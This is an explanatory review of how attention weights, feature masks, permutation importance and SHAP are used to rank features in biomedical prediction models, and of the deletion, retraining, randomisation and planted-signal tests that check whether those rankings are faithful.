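# Attention weights, feature masks and permutation importance as explanations of biomedical models

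## What a feature ranking is and what it is taken to show

A feature ranking is a list of a predictive model's inputs, ordered by a score meant to show how much the model relies on each. The inputs, called features, may be gene expression levels, laboratory values, diagnosis codes or anything else a hospital or laboratory records about a patient. Biomedical papers that use machine learning now routinely include feature rankings. The models, often neural networks or large collections of decision trees, combine so many features in so many ways that nobody can tell from the model itself why it made a prediction. Methods that try to explain these predictions are called explainable artificial intelligence.

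In a typical paper, researchers train a model to predict a diagnosis, report its accuracy on patients they held back from training, and list the ten or twenty features with the highest scores. They describe the list as an account of how the model reaches its predictions. They note that earlier studies have linked several of the listed genes to the disease, and propose the others as candidates for new work. A recent review, *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, gives the favourable view that rankings let researchers audit a model against clinical knowledge and help biologists decide which genes and pathways to look at next.

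### Two published examples

In *IGCN*, Ozdemir, Vashishath and Bozdag (2025) built a neural network that classifies patients by combining several kinds of molecular data, such as gene activity, chemical marks on DNA (methylation) and short regulatory molecules (microRNAs). Averaged over ten runs, it identified which of five molecular subtypes a breast tumour belonged to with 87% accuracy, and distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition with 82% accuracy. One layer, the feature ranking module, gives each feature an attention weight for each patient, and the network multiplies the patient's measurements by these weights before processing them further. To rank the features, the researchers averaged the weights within each subtype or diagnosis and listed the top ten features of each data type.

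They support the lists mainly with earlier literature. For instance, the gene ID1 ranks first or second among the methylation features in every breast cancer subtype, and other groups have linked it to aggressive tumours. Four of the listed genes also belong to PAM50, a standard gene panel for breast cancer. This overlap is some evidence that the ranking picked up real signal, but it adds little about tumour biology because PAM50 also supplied the subtype labels that the network learned to predict.

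The Alzheimer's lists are harder to interpret because the top tens for patients and for healthy people share 28 of their 30 entries. This overlap does not prove the ranking wrong, since a model could use one gene to recognise both groups, with high values pointing to one and low values to the other. But the overlap may instead come from the way the module computes weights. It bases each weight on the size of the measurement and uses the same learned parameters for all genes of a data type, so two genes with equal values in a patient get equal weights whatever their role in the disease. Ozdemir and colleagues found that performance fell when they removed a different attention layer, which balances the data types against each other, but they describe no such test of the feature ranking module in the main paper.

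Permutation importance is the other common way to rank features. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional data-driven approach to surgical plan optimization and postoperative residual tumor*, used records of 118 women with advanced ovarian cancer to predict how much tumour would remain after surgery: none visible, up to one centimetre, or more. Their network received clinical facts such as the cancer's stage and the blood marker CA125, counts of immune cells from abdominal fluid, and the type of operation. It classified 17 of 24 test patients correctly. The researchers then shuffled each feature's values among the test patients ten times and recorded the average loss of accuracy. Type of operation ranked first with a loss of 0.071, followed by two groups of T cells with 0.013 and 0.012. With 24 patients, one changed prediction moves accuracy by about 0.042, so the score for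 type of operation amounts to fewer than two patients and each T cell score to about a third of one.

One of the three categories of the leading feature, type of operation, is "laparoscopic biopsy only". It covers 20 women from whom surgeons took a sample without trying to remove the tumour, typically because it had spread too far or the patient was too ill. For these women, the type of operation largely reveals the outcome the model is meant to predict.

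When Yang and colleagues applied SHAP, another scoring method, to the same network, stage (0.433) and CA125 (0.352) ranked highest and type of operation dropped to 0.021. The two methods use different scales, so only the order of the features can be compared, and it changed completely. The researchers preferred the SHAP result, which ranked T cells carrying PD-1, a protein that marks exhausted immune cells, highly. From this score, computed from a fitted model, they suggested that giving patients PD-1-blocking drugs before surgery might help surgeons remove more of the tumour. They call the study a proof of concept and ask for prospective trials.

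### Reliance, association and cause

Arguing from a feature's score to a treatment involves three separate claims. Reliance means that the model's output depends on the feature. Association means that knowing the feature helps predict who has the disease. Cause means that changing the feature would change the disease.

An example adapted from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can rely on a feature that is not associated with a disease, and that a feature associated with the disease need not cause it. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at all ages. Blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people. A model that uses both features will correct for this, because a high reading is more suspicious at thirty than at eighty. It therefore relies on age, although age alone does not help predict who has the disease.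 Blood pressure is associated with the disease, but only as its consequence. A drug that lowers blood pressure would lower the model's estimate of risk without affecting the disease.

Statisticians call a feature like age in this example a suppressor variable because the model uses it to remove irrelevant variation from another feature. For a minimal example, let y be the outcome, x₂ a quantity unrelated to y, and x₁ = y − x₂. The model x₁ + x₂ then recovers y perfectly and gives both features the same weight, even though x₂ alone is useless for prediction. Haufe and colleagues collect results showing that permutation importance, SHAP and several other popular methods assign importance to suppressors. They regard this as a serious defect. People use rankings to check models against expert knowledge, find new biology and choose interventions, and all of these uses depend on a highly ranked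 feature having something to do with the disease.

A fair reply is that the model's predictions get worse without age, so a score of reliance that left age out would be wrong. On this view the ranking is correct, and the mistake is to infer association from it. Both sides can agree that authors need to state which claim their list supports. Haufe and colleagues complain that the developers of these methods rarely do so either.

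A feature can be associated with a disease in more than one sense. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers. The doctor may ask which of them are linked to the disease at all, which are still needed once all the others are known, or which could be replaced by a chosen set of others. Two markers may each be unrelated to the disease but together determine it exactly, for example if illness occurs exactly when one of them is present without the other. A marker that nearly duplicates another linked to the disease is also linked to it, but adds almost no information, so a model can ignore it with almost no loss. A gene's absence from a ranking is therefore poor evidence that the gene has no link to the disease. Ewald and colleagues stress that a single importance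 score cannot be used to answer more than one of the doctor's questions.

Inferring cause from association is especially risky in hospital data, because many features record what doctors did. In models that predict death from sepsis, high-ranking features often include the dose of drugs that support blood pressure. The review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* notes that such features may simply reflect how ill the patient already was or how treatment was going. In brain imaging, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data-driven vestibular fMRI in PPPD and residual dizziness after BPPV* that a highly scored feature may stem from the scanner site, head movement or medication.

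Modhukur, Patel and Lingasamy (2026), in *Beyond XAI*, propose that cancer researchers match the terms they use for a feature to the evidence for it. A feature supported only by a score is "model-important". It becomes a candidate biomarker when independent samples reproduce its association with the disease, and a functionally supported target only when an experiment that alters the molecule also alters something relevant to the disease. They applied the rule to an earlier paper from their own circle, whose title called the gene NR5A1 a "candidate biomarker and druggable target" in ovarian cancer. The laboratory support consisted of tests on 18 genes in ten tumours, without correction for the number of genes tested, and nobody had shown that the tumours depend on NR5A1. Under the rule, the gene is only "model-important", as the PD-1 cells in the surgery study would be if judged by their SHAP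 scores alone.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge explanations by their faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what the model's output depends on, and their plausibility, the degree to which they look right to a person with domain knowledge. The two are easy to confuse. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a language-processing paper that biomedical authors also cite, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

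An explanation can demonstrably benefit users without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, yet the highlights would have no connection with how the model works. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, apply the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness to biomedicine. They put faithfulness first because a plausible but unfaithful explanation can persuade users that a model follows a rationale it does not.

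Comparing top-ranked genes with the literature, as the IGCN study does, tests whether a ranking is plausible, and in cancer genomics that test is easy to pass. Modhukur and colleagues cite an earlier finding that many randomly chosen gene signatures are associated with breast cancer outcome, so a list can look biologically sensible without identifying anything specific. A faithful ranking can also look wrong. A doctor who knows that a disease is equally common at all ages may reject a model because age ranks near the top, even though the model is using age to make a sensible correction.

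Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any list of ten features leaves out most of what a large model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can find a counterexample to every method, and they prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

### One patient or the whole dataset

A local explanation concerns one patient's prediction, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, illustrate the difference with warnings of low blood pressure during surgery. A global explanation lists the features that most consistently drive the warnings across all patients. With a local explanation, the anaesthetist can see why the model has flagged a particular patient at a particular moment, and they consider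 this kind more useful at the bedside.

Permutation importance is usually global, because it measures error over a group of patients. Attention weights are local, but a study such as IGCN makes them global by averaging them. Averaging can hide differences between patients. In the ovarian study, one group of T cells raised the predicted chance of a small remaining tumour in 38% of cases and lowered it in 62%. A global bar chart of average effect sizes would show that these cells affect the model's predictions, but not that the direction of the effect varies between patients.

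### The scores in brief

An attention weight is a number, usually between 0 and 1, by which a network multiplies one element's representation when it combines several. The network computes new weights for each patient, so collecting them takes no extra computation, and researchers often read them as importance scores. Wang and colleagues call this reading a common confusion in the clinical literature.

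A feature mask is a set of values, one per feature, that determine how much of each feature to keep in the model's input. A training procedure searches for a mask that keeps as little as possible while preserving the prediction, and the features with the highest mask values rank first. The IGCN module resembles a mask in that its weights multiply the inputs directly.

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when one feature's values are shuffled among patients. Shuffling leaves the feature's overall distribution intact but breaks its connection with the outcome and the other features. The method needs no access to the model's internals.

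Authors often present these scores alongside two others, SHAP and integrated gradients. SHAP divides a prediction among the features. It starts from the model's average output, adds the patient's feature values one at a time and measures how much each changes the prediction. Because the result depends on the order, SHAP averages over many orders, which amounts to averaging each feature's contribution over many subsets of the others. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a reference input, such as an average patient, to the actual one. For each feature, it averages the output's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the feature's total change. For a linear model with coefficient βᵢ, a common form of SHAP gives feature i the score βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where xᵢ is the patient's value and μᵢ the average. Integrated gradients gives the same score if the reference is the average patient.

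*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several versions of SHAP, and the choice between them affects whether a score reflects reliance or association. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of filling in the features that SHAP has not yet revealed. The "interventional" version ignores how these features relate to the known ones, while the "observational" version takes those relations into account. The researchers trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, so the interventional version gave it a score of zero. The observational version gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with features that the model does use.

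Assigning importance to features the model does not use looks like an error if the aim is to describe the model, but it can help if the aim is to find genes. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues took real gene expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one because it assigned importance to informative genes that the model had left out.

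## How a ranking can be tested against the model

The correct feature ranking for a trained network is unknown, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They delete highly ranked features and measure how the prediction changes, randomize the model and check whether the ranking changes, or build datasets in which they know which features matter. Biomedical researchers took these tests from work on images and text, which also provides most of the evidence on how reliable the tests are.

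### Deleting the top features

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that classify text, defined two deletion scores that later studies have widely adopted. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for patient x, let r be the top-ranked features, and let x \ r be the patient's record without them. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

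sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's predicted probability when the top-ranked features are removed, and it should be large if the ranking is faithful. Sufficiency is the fall when only those features are kept. It should be small for a faithful ranking because, despite the name, a low score means that the features suffice.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.80 probability of dying in hospital, and a ranking lists lactate first, followed by age, creatinine, heart rate and sodium. We remove a feature by replacing its value with the average patient's. With all five replaced, the model returns 0.10. Restoring the patient's own values adds 0.30 for lactate, 0.20 for age, 0.12 for creatinine, 0.06 for heart rate and 0.02 for sodium. The last two columns of the table give the average result for a random ranking.

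| Features removed or kept | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Lactate, age | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Lactate, age, creatinine | 0.80 − 0.18 = 0.62 | 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The features' effects in this example are additive, so the two scores always sum to 0.70 and the second adds no information. When features duplicate each other, one score no longer determines the other. If a model treats creatinine and urea as interchangeable signs of kidney failure, deleting creatinine alone changes nothing and comprehensiveness is zero. Yet creatinine alone may be enough to maintain the prediction, which gives a good sufficiency score. Comprehensiveness can even be negative, when deleting the features makes the model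 more confident.

The result also depends on how many features one deletes. DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs, from the top 1% to the top 50% of words. Imaging studies often delete in small steps and report the area under the resulting probability curve, where a smaller area indicates a better ranking. They may also do the reverse, adding the top features back to an empty image, in which case a larger area is better.

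### Why a random ranking is the minimum control

Deleting almost any feature lowers a confident prediction, so a ranking's comprehensiveness has to be compared with that of a random ranking. In the example, two features picked at random score 0.28 on average, so a ranking that scores 0.28 is no better than chance. The random ranking has to remove the same number of features in the same way. DeYoung and colleagues average ten random rankings because a single one can score well by chance.

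Comparing an explanation with random scores can change the conclusion about it. One of DeYoung and colleagues' datasets consists of reports of clinical trials, and the task is to tell whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not affect an outcome. Attention weights matched the passages that human readers had marked as evidence far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). But their comprehensiveness was −0.002, against −0.001 for random scores, so the explanation was plausible but deletion gave no evidence that it was faithful. The model was also poor at the task, which DeYoung and colleagues think tends to reduce such differences. Established methods can also fail this comparison on clinical data. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a benchmark on MIMIC-IV, a public database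 of hospital records, and found two that did worse than random scores in three of nine combinations of model and task.

The best attainable score depends on the model too. If all five features in the example contributed 0.14 each, every ranking would score 0.28 with two features deleted, so even a perfect ranking could not beat a random one. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to show how much these limits vary and concludes that comparing raw deletion scores between models can mislead. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) still makes such a comparison. Its rankings beat a random control, but it then treats larger drops in a new model than in a standard one as a sign of stronger faithfulness. The drops may be larger because the new model relies mostly on fewer features.

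Beating a random order shows only that a ranking carries some information about what changes the model's output. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) adds a second control, a filter that finds edges in an image without using the model. For a table of patients, the equivalent would be to rank features by their plain correlation with the outcome, or by how far the patient's values lie from the average. If a method cannot beat such a control, we have little reason to think it reveals how the model works.

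### The choice of filler value

Most clinical models need a value for every feature, so deleting a feature means replacing its value with a filler. Suppose the filler for sodium is zero, a level no living patient has. The model was not trained on any such record, so its output there is extrapolation. If that output were 0.35, sodium would appear to contribute 0.45, more than lactate, even though the model barely uses sodium for real patients.

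A model can fail on altered inputs mainly because they are unlike its training data. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with an average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there.

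In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a network that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. A simple check for this bias is to compare how often a model predicts each class on intact records and on records with random gaps. Sridhar and colleagues propose a small linear correction to the model's outputs, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs agree with those on intact ones. They tested it on scans, medical exam questions and tables of clinical measurements. In the tables, they replaced masked values with averages, which are less extreme than zeros but can still produce odd combinations, such as a newborn with an average adult's blood pressure.

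If the filler that replaces deleted features pushes a model towards "healthy", any ranking will seem to pass the deletion test for patients with tumours and fail it for healthy people. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) found such differences between classes in experiments on four datasets, and the fillers with the best average results often had the largest differences. It suggests testing individual cases with several fillers that push towards different classes. Reporting scores separately for each class would also expose the problem.

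Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, even for a linear model, the choice of filler determines which explanation method scores best. If the model's output is a sum of terms βᵢxᵢ, setting feature i to zero changes the output by βᵢxᵢ, so the best ranking orders features by that product. Adding random noise to the feature instead changes the output in proportion to βᵢ alone, so the best ranking orders features by their coefficients. By the same reasoning, filling in the average μᵢ changes the output by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is exactly the SHAP score for a linear model, so SHAP scores best by construction. With this filler, a patient with average lactate will show no effect of lactate, even if the model is more sensitive to lactate than to any other feature.

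For image networks, Picard and colleagues found a trade-off among the common fillers: those that removed information well also made the images less realistic. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared ways of removing image patches from the input to a breast MRI classifier. When they replaced patches with extreme black, six explanation methods had areas under the deletion curve (lower is better) between 0.346 and 0.358, and random deletion had 0.355, so the methods appeared no more useful than random deletion. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network, without using a filler, the two best methods scored 0.336 and random deletion 0.512. However, their classifier was right only 57% of the time, and this kind of blocking requires a transformer, a network that processes its input as separate pieces linked by attention.

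Deletion scores also suit some types of methods better than others. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) regard the weak results of raw attention in their tests as partly expected, because the tests measure effects on the output, whereas attention weights mostly describe relations between parts of the input. This description of attention weights is fair, but the weak results still count against using them to measure how much a model relies on each part of its input.

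A developer can also inflate the scores on purpose. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that exploits the difference between altered and ordinary inputs. On the clinical trial reports, it raised the comprehensiveness of a random ranking from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing classification performance. A high deletion score is therefore good evidence only if the model's predictions on the altered records are sensible and the result holds with a different filler.

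### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues designed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to deal with altered inputs that differ from the model's training data. They score the features of every case in the training and test data, replace the top-scoring share with an average value, train a new model from scratch on the altered data and measure its accuracy. They repeat this for shares from 10% to 90%, with five training runs for each share. The better the ranking, the faster accuracy should fall. Because the new model is trained on data with the same kind of replacements, the altered test cases are no longer unlike its training data.

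On three large collections of photographs, integrated gradients and two other common gradient methods did no better than random removal and usually did worse. Two variants that combine the scores from many noisy copies of an image did much better than random.

ROAR's weakness is that it never tests the original model. Suppose the original model relies on creatinine and ignores urea, which carries the same information. A correct ranking puts creatinine first, but when creatinine is removed, the new model learns to use urea and accuracy stays about the same, so the ranking looks wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend looking for a sudden fall in accuracy once the last duplicate feature is removed. A ranking can also pass the test if it favors features that predict the outcome well but that the original model never used. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly treats ROAR more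 as a measure of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset. In the terms used earlier, ROAR tests association more than reliance.

In their own demonstration, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, four of which carried a signal about the outcome. They then removed features in the order of the worst possible ranking, which put the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until they began to remove the four with the signal. They concluded that retraining had corrected a false result. But their formula also adds a shared disturbance to all 16 features. The 12 features contain the disturbance without the signal, so a fitted linear model can use them as suppressors, like age in the blood pressure example. The original model did rely on them, so the result without retraining was at least partly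 correct.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, updated 2026) gives an even simpler counterexample. Two yes-or-no markers are independent, and the outcome equals the first. An explanation method names the first marker for some models and the second for others. Its answer is then replaced with a fixed rule that always names the first. The ROAR score improves even though the rule does not depend on the model, because removing the first marker destroys all information about the outcome.

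They found the same effect in practice. Blurring an explanation of an image cannot add information about the model, but one form of blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. When the explanation is blurred, the pixels removed form solid patches, and removing these takes out more information than removing scattered pixels. Accuracy was 71% after half of each bird photograph was removed as scattered random pixels, but 28% when the half was one random rectangle. Blurring has no direct counterpart in a table of laboratory values, but the rectangle result suggests a stricter random control for gene data, which is to remove random groups of genes that rise and fall together, because removing scattered genes leaves their near-duplicates in the data.

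On ordinary tabular data, ROAR may fail to separate methods. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared five methods and found gaps of about 0.007 between scores near 0.4, with overlapping uncertainty. On one dataset, accuracy rose slightly after the top 5–10% of features were removed. Biomedical researchers have also used ROAR. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applied it to brain recordings in autism, with random removal as a control.

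### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, test explanations by changing the model while keeping the input fixed. They compute explanations for a trained network, then replace its learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. At each stage they compare the new explanations with the originals. In a second version they randomise a single layer at a time and leave the others as trained. Their measures of similarity include the correlation between the old and new rankings.

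They also shuffle the labels among the training cases, train a network until it has memorised more than 95% of the false labels, and compare its explanations with those of a network trained on the true labels. If an explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random, it cannot show how scans relate to diagnoses.

Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and one built on it, failed because they gave nearly the same pictures for trained and random networks. The pictures resembled the output of an edge detector. Plain gradients passed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, because the signs of the scores changed immediately but their sizes stayed similar. The formula for a linear model, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), may explain the similar sizes, since a patient's most extreme values still tend to get large scores when the coefficients are random. A similar ranking after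 randomisation may therefore reflect how unusual the patient's values are.

Label shuffling would be a useful test of the IGCN lists for Alzheimer's disease, which were nearly the same for patients and healthy people. If a network trained on shuffled diagnoses produced much the same lists, the original lists would reflect the size of the measurements and provide little information about the disease.

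Passing a parameter randomisation test proves much less about an explanation than failing one. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls sensitivity to the parameters a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that pure noise gets close to the best possible score, because two unrelated noise patterns have nothing in common. They also explain that a faithful method may do badly. If the lower layers of a network filter out a feature, it can't affect the output whatever the upper layers contain, so a faithful score for it stays near zero before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that bypass layers, so randomising one layer changes their outputs only partly, and a faithful explanation should also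 change only partly. In their experiments, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients on a deletion test, although plain gradients did better on the randomisation test.

The test is best used to reject a method whose output barely changes when all the model's learned parameters are randomised. It should not be used to rank the methods that remain. Recent users have responded to some of the criticism. For example, *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports similarity after full randomisation and omits the image-similarity index that Binder and colleagues criticised.

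### Planting a known signal

The remaining approach is to simulate data in which the relevant features are known, as Chen and colleagues did with a drug response that depended on 40 genes. The score is the number of those features that appear near the top of the ranking. Unlike deletion, this test doesn't require replacement values for removed features, and its score is easy to understand.

However, the planted signal shows what the model should use, which may differ from what it does use. If the model has learned little, even a faithful ranking will miss the planted genes, so the 2022 review recommends reporting the model's accuracy alongside the result. High accuracy is not enough when genes are correlated, because the model can predict well from an unplanted gene that is correlated with a planted one. A faithful ranking will include that gene and score lower as a result, which is why the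 more literal of the two rankings did worse in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

A test with planted features is most convincing when the other features are independent noise, because an accurate model must then use the planted ones. Few biological datasets are like that, and success on such data may not carry over to thousands of correlated genes. Planted signals are also useful for checking the other tests. Baer et al. (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, place signals at known times in artificial recordings and compare deletion scores with the true locations to find out when the two disagree.

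In medical imaging, researchers often use a doctor's outline of a tumour in place of a planted signal and score a heatmap by how much of it falls inside. This is risky because nobody controlled what else in the image predicts the diagnosis. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) used 3,064 brain scan images from 233 patients. Earlier researchers had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted without the tumour. A change to the training procedure raised the share of the heatmap inside the outline from 11% to 18%, but three tests of faithfulness disagreed about whether the change helped. The new model scored better when regions were added back (0.78 against 0.73), the old one scored better when pixels were deleted (0.36 against 0.41, where lower is better), and both scored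 0.57 when whole regions were deleted. For tumours of the pituitary gland, both models were right about 94% of the time or more with less than 6% of the heatmap inside the tumour. Either the models used other parts of the image or the heatmaps were wrong, and overlap with the outline cannot show which.

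## How attention weights become a ranking and why weight is not influence

An attention layer uses its weights to combine several elements, such as a patient's visits, laboratory values or genes, into one summary for the rest of the network. An element's effect on the prediction also depends on what its representation contains and how later layers use it, and the weight reflects neither.

### From scores to an output

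The computation has four steps. The layer first gives each element i a score eᵢ, usually by comparing its representation with a learned vector or with a vector from elsewhere in the network, called the query. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to 1:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

Next, the layer multiplies each element's value vector vᵢ by its weight αᵢ and adds up the results to get the summary c = Σ αᵢvᵢ. In simple models the value vector is the element's representation, whereas transformers compute it separately. An output layer then turns the summary into a prediction. In the simplest case it computes y = w·c + b, where w and b are learned, and converts y into a probability.

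In this simple case, the output is y = Σ αᵢuᵢ + b, where uᵢ = w·vᵢ is the value contribution of feature i. Feature i adds αᵢuᵢ to the output, but a ranking by attention weight leaves out uᵢ.

Suppose a model with b = 0 predicts sepsis from three laboratory values, and a positive output means that sepsis is more likely than not.

| Feature | Score | Attention weight | Value contribution | Product | Output after removal | Fall in output |
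|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 1.79 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | −0.25 | 0.21 |
| Platelet count | 1.10 | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.30 | 0.37 | −0.41 |
| Lactate | 0.00 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 | −0.27 | 0.23 |

The products sum to −0.04, so the model narrowly predicts "no sepsis". Sodium has the highest weight but contributes least. The platelet count contributes most, and it shifts the prediction away from sepsis.

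The last two columns show the effect of removing one feature and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1. Without sodium, the weights of the platelet count and lactate rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output falls to −0.25. In general, removing feature i lowers the output by αᵢ(uᵢ − y)/(1 − αᵢ). The effect therefore depends on how far the feature's value contribution is from the weighted average of all the value contributions. Removing sodium lowers the output by more than its product of 0.06 because its large weight passes to the other two features. If all three value contributions were equal, removing any one feature would change nothing, whatever its weight.

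### Reading a ranking from the weights

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) describes an attention network for health records that ranks both visits and the medical codes recorded at each visit. The network learns a vector for each code and adds up the vectors of the codes at visit j to get vⱼ. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward, reads the visits from latest to earliest and produces one attention weight αⱼ per visit. A second recurrent network produces a vector βⱼ for each visit, whose entries lie between −1 and 1 and scale or reverse the individual entries of vⱼ. The summary of the visits is c = Σ αⱼ(βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ), where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and an output layer with weights W turns c into a prediction.

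Choi and colleagues rank visits by αⱼ, but for codes they use a fuller formula. If Eₖ is the vector of code k and xⱼₖ is 1 when visit j includes the code, its contribution is

ωⱼₖ = αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ) xⱼₖ

This corresponds to the product column in the table, because it multiplies the attention weight by everything else between the code and the output. The ranking of visits lacks this correction. A visit with a high αⱼ may contain codes whose contributions are small or cancel each other out.

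The contributions and a constant add up exactly to the model's output before it is converted to a probability. But the formula holds the attention weights fixed, although each code also helps determine them. Choi and colleagues added two drugs for irregular heartbeat to one heart failure patient's record. The drugs received negative contributions, but the contributions of two heart disease codes at the last visit also shrank, so some of the drugs' effect on the model showed up under other codes. The predicted risk fell from 0.247 to 0.217. Choi and colleagues took this as a sign that proper medication can help, but the model's response to an edited record cannot support that causal claim.

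RETAIN's extra structure did not reduce its accuracy. Its AUROC for heart failure was 0.871, the same as an ordinary recurrent network's. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

Graph attention networks need a further step to produce a ranking. The nodes might be genes, with edges between genes whose proteins interact. The network computes each gene's new representation as a weighted sum of its neighbours' representations, so attention weights belong to edges rather than genes. Most networks also compute several sets of weights in parallel, called heads. To rank genes, researchers can average each edge's weight over the heads, then average or sum the results over each gene's edges. *Graph Attention Network-Based Detection of Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2026) ranked brain regions this way, using sums, and its top five regions differed from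 those that SHAP ranked highest.

In the standard design, the weights used to combine a gene's neighbours sum to 1, so adding them up gives every gene the same score. A useful score has to use the weights on edges in the other direction, which the gene receives when its neighbours update their own representations.

The shape of the graph can determine the ranking. Suppose a network has each gene divide a total weight of 1 equally among its neighbours. Gene A has one neighbour, which has no other neighbours, so A receives a weight of 1. Gene B has 50 neighbours with 20 neighbours each, so it receives 0.05 from each of them, or 2.5 in total. Averaging the weights a gene receives puts A first and summing them puts B first, although the network has learned nothing about either gene. A sensible control is to compute the same ranking with equal weights on the same graph.

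For each genetic variant, *Incorporating contextual information into KGWAS for interpretable GWAS discovery* (2026) keeps the k genes with the highest scores before softmax, then keeps the k highest-scoring genes for each of those genes, instead of scoring each gene across the whole graph. Comparing scores only among the neighbours of one variant or gene removes the problem of unequal neighbour counts, but the scores still leave out the value vectors.

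### Why a high weight can have little influence

In the sodium example, weight differs from influence for the simplest reason, a small value contribution. *Order in the Court* (2021) credits Kobayashi and colleagues with a remedy that takes the size of the value vectors into account. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector would move sodium to the bottom of the ranking. But length doesn't fully capture the value contribution, because a long vector can point in a direction that has no effect on the output layer's result.

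Attention weights are also always positive, because softmax produces them, so strong evidence against a disease can get the same weight as evidence for it. Multiplying the weights by vector length does not fix this, since lengths are never negative.

Similar weights can also accompany different outcomes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined language models told not to use a certain word. Among the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.012 when the model complied and 0.011 when it did not. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal and warns against reading them as a measure of how the model uses the information.

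Earlier layers may mix the features before the attention layer weights them. After a recurrent network has processed a record, the vector at lactate's position can also contain information about sodium and the platelet count, so a high weight there may reflect any of the three. Good predictions do not rule this out. Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, studied tasks in which the answer depends on only a small part of the input, and found that training can produce accurate models whose attention fails to identify that part.

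Features can also affect the output by other routes. Many networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so information can bypass the attention step. A feature can also change the weights of other features, as the drugs did in RETAIN.

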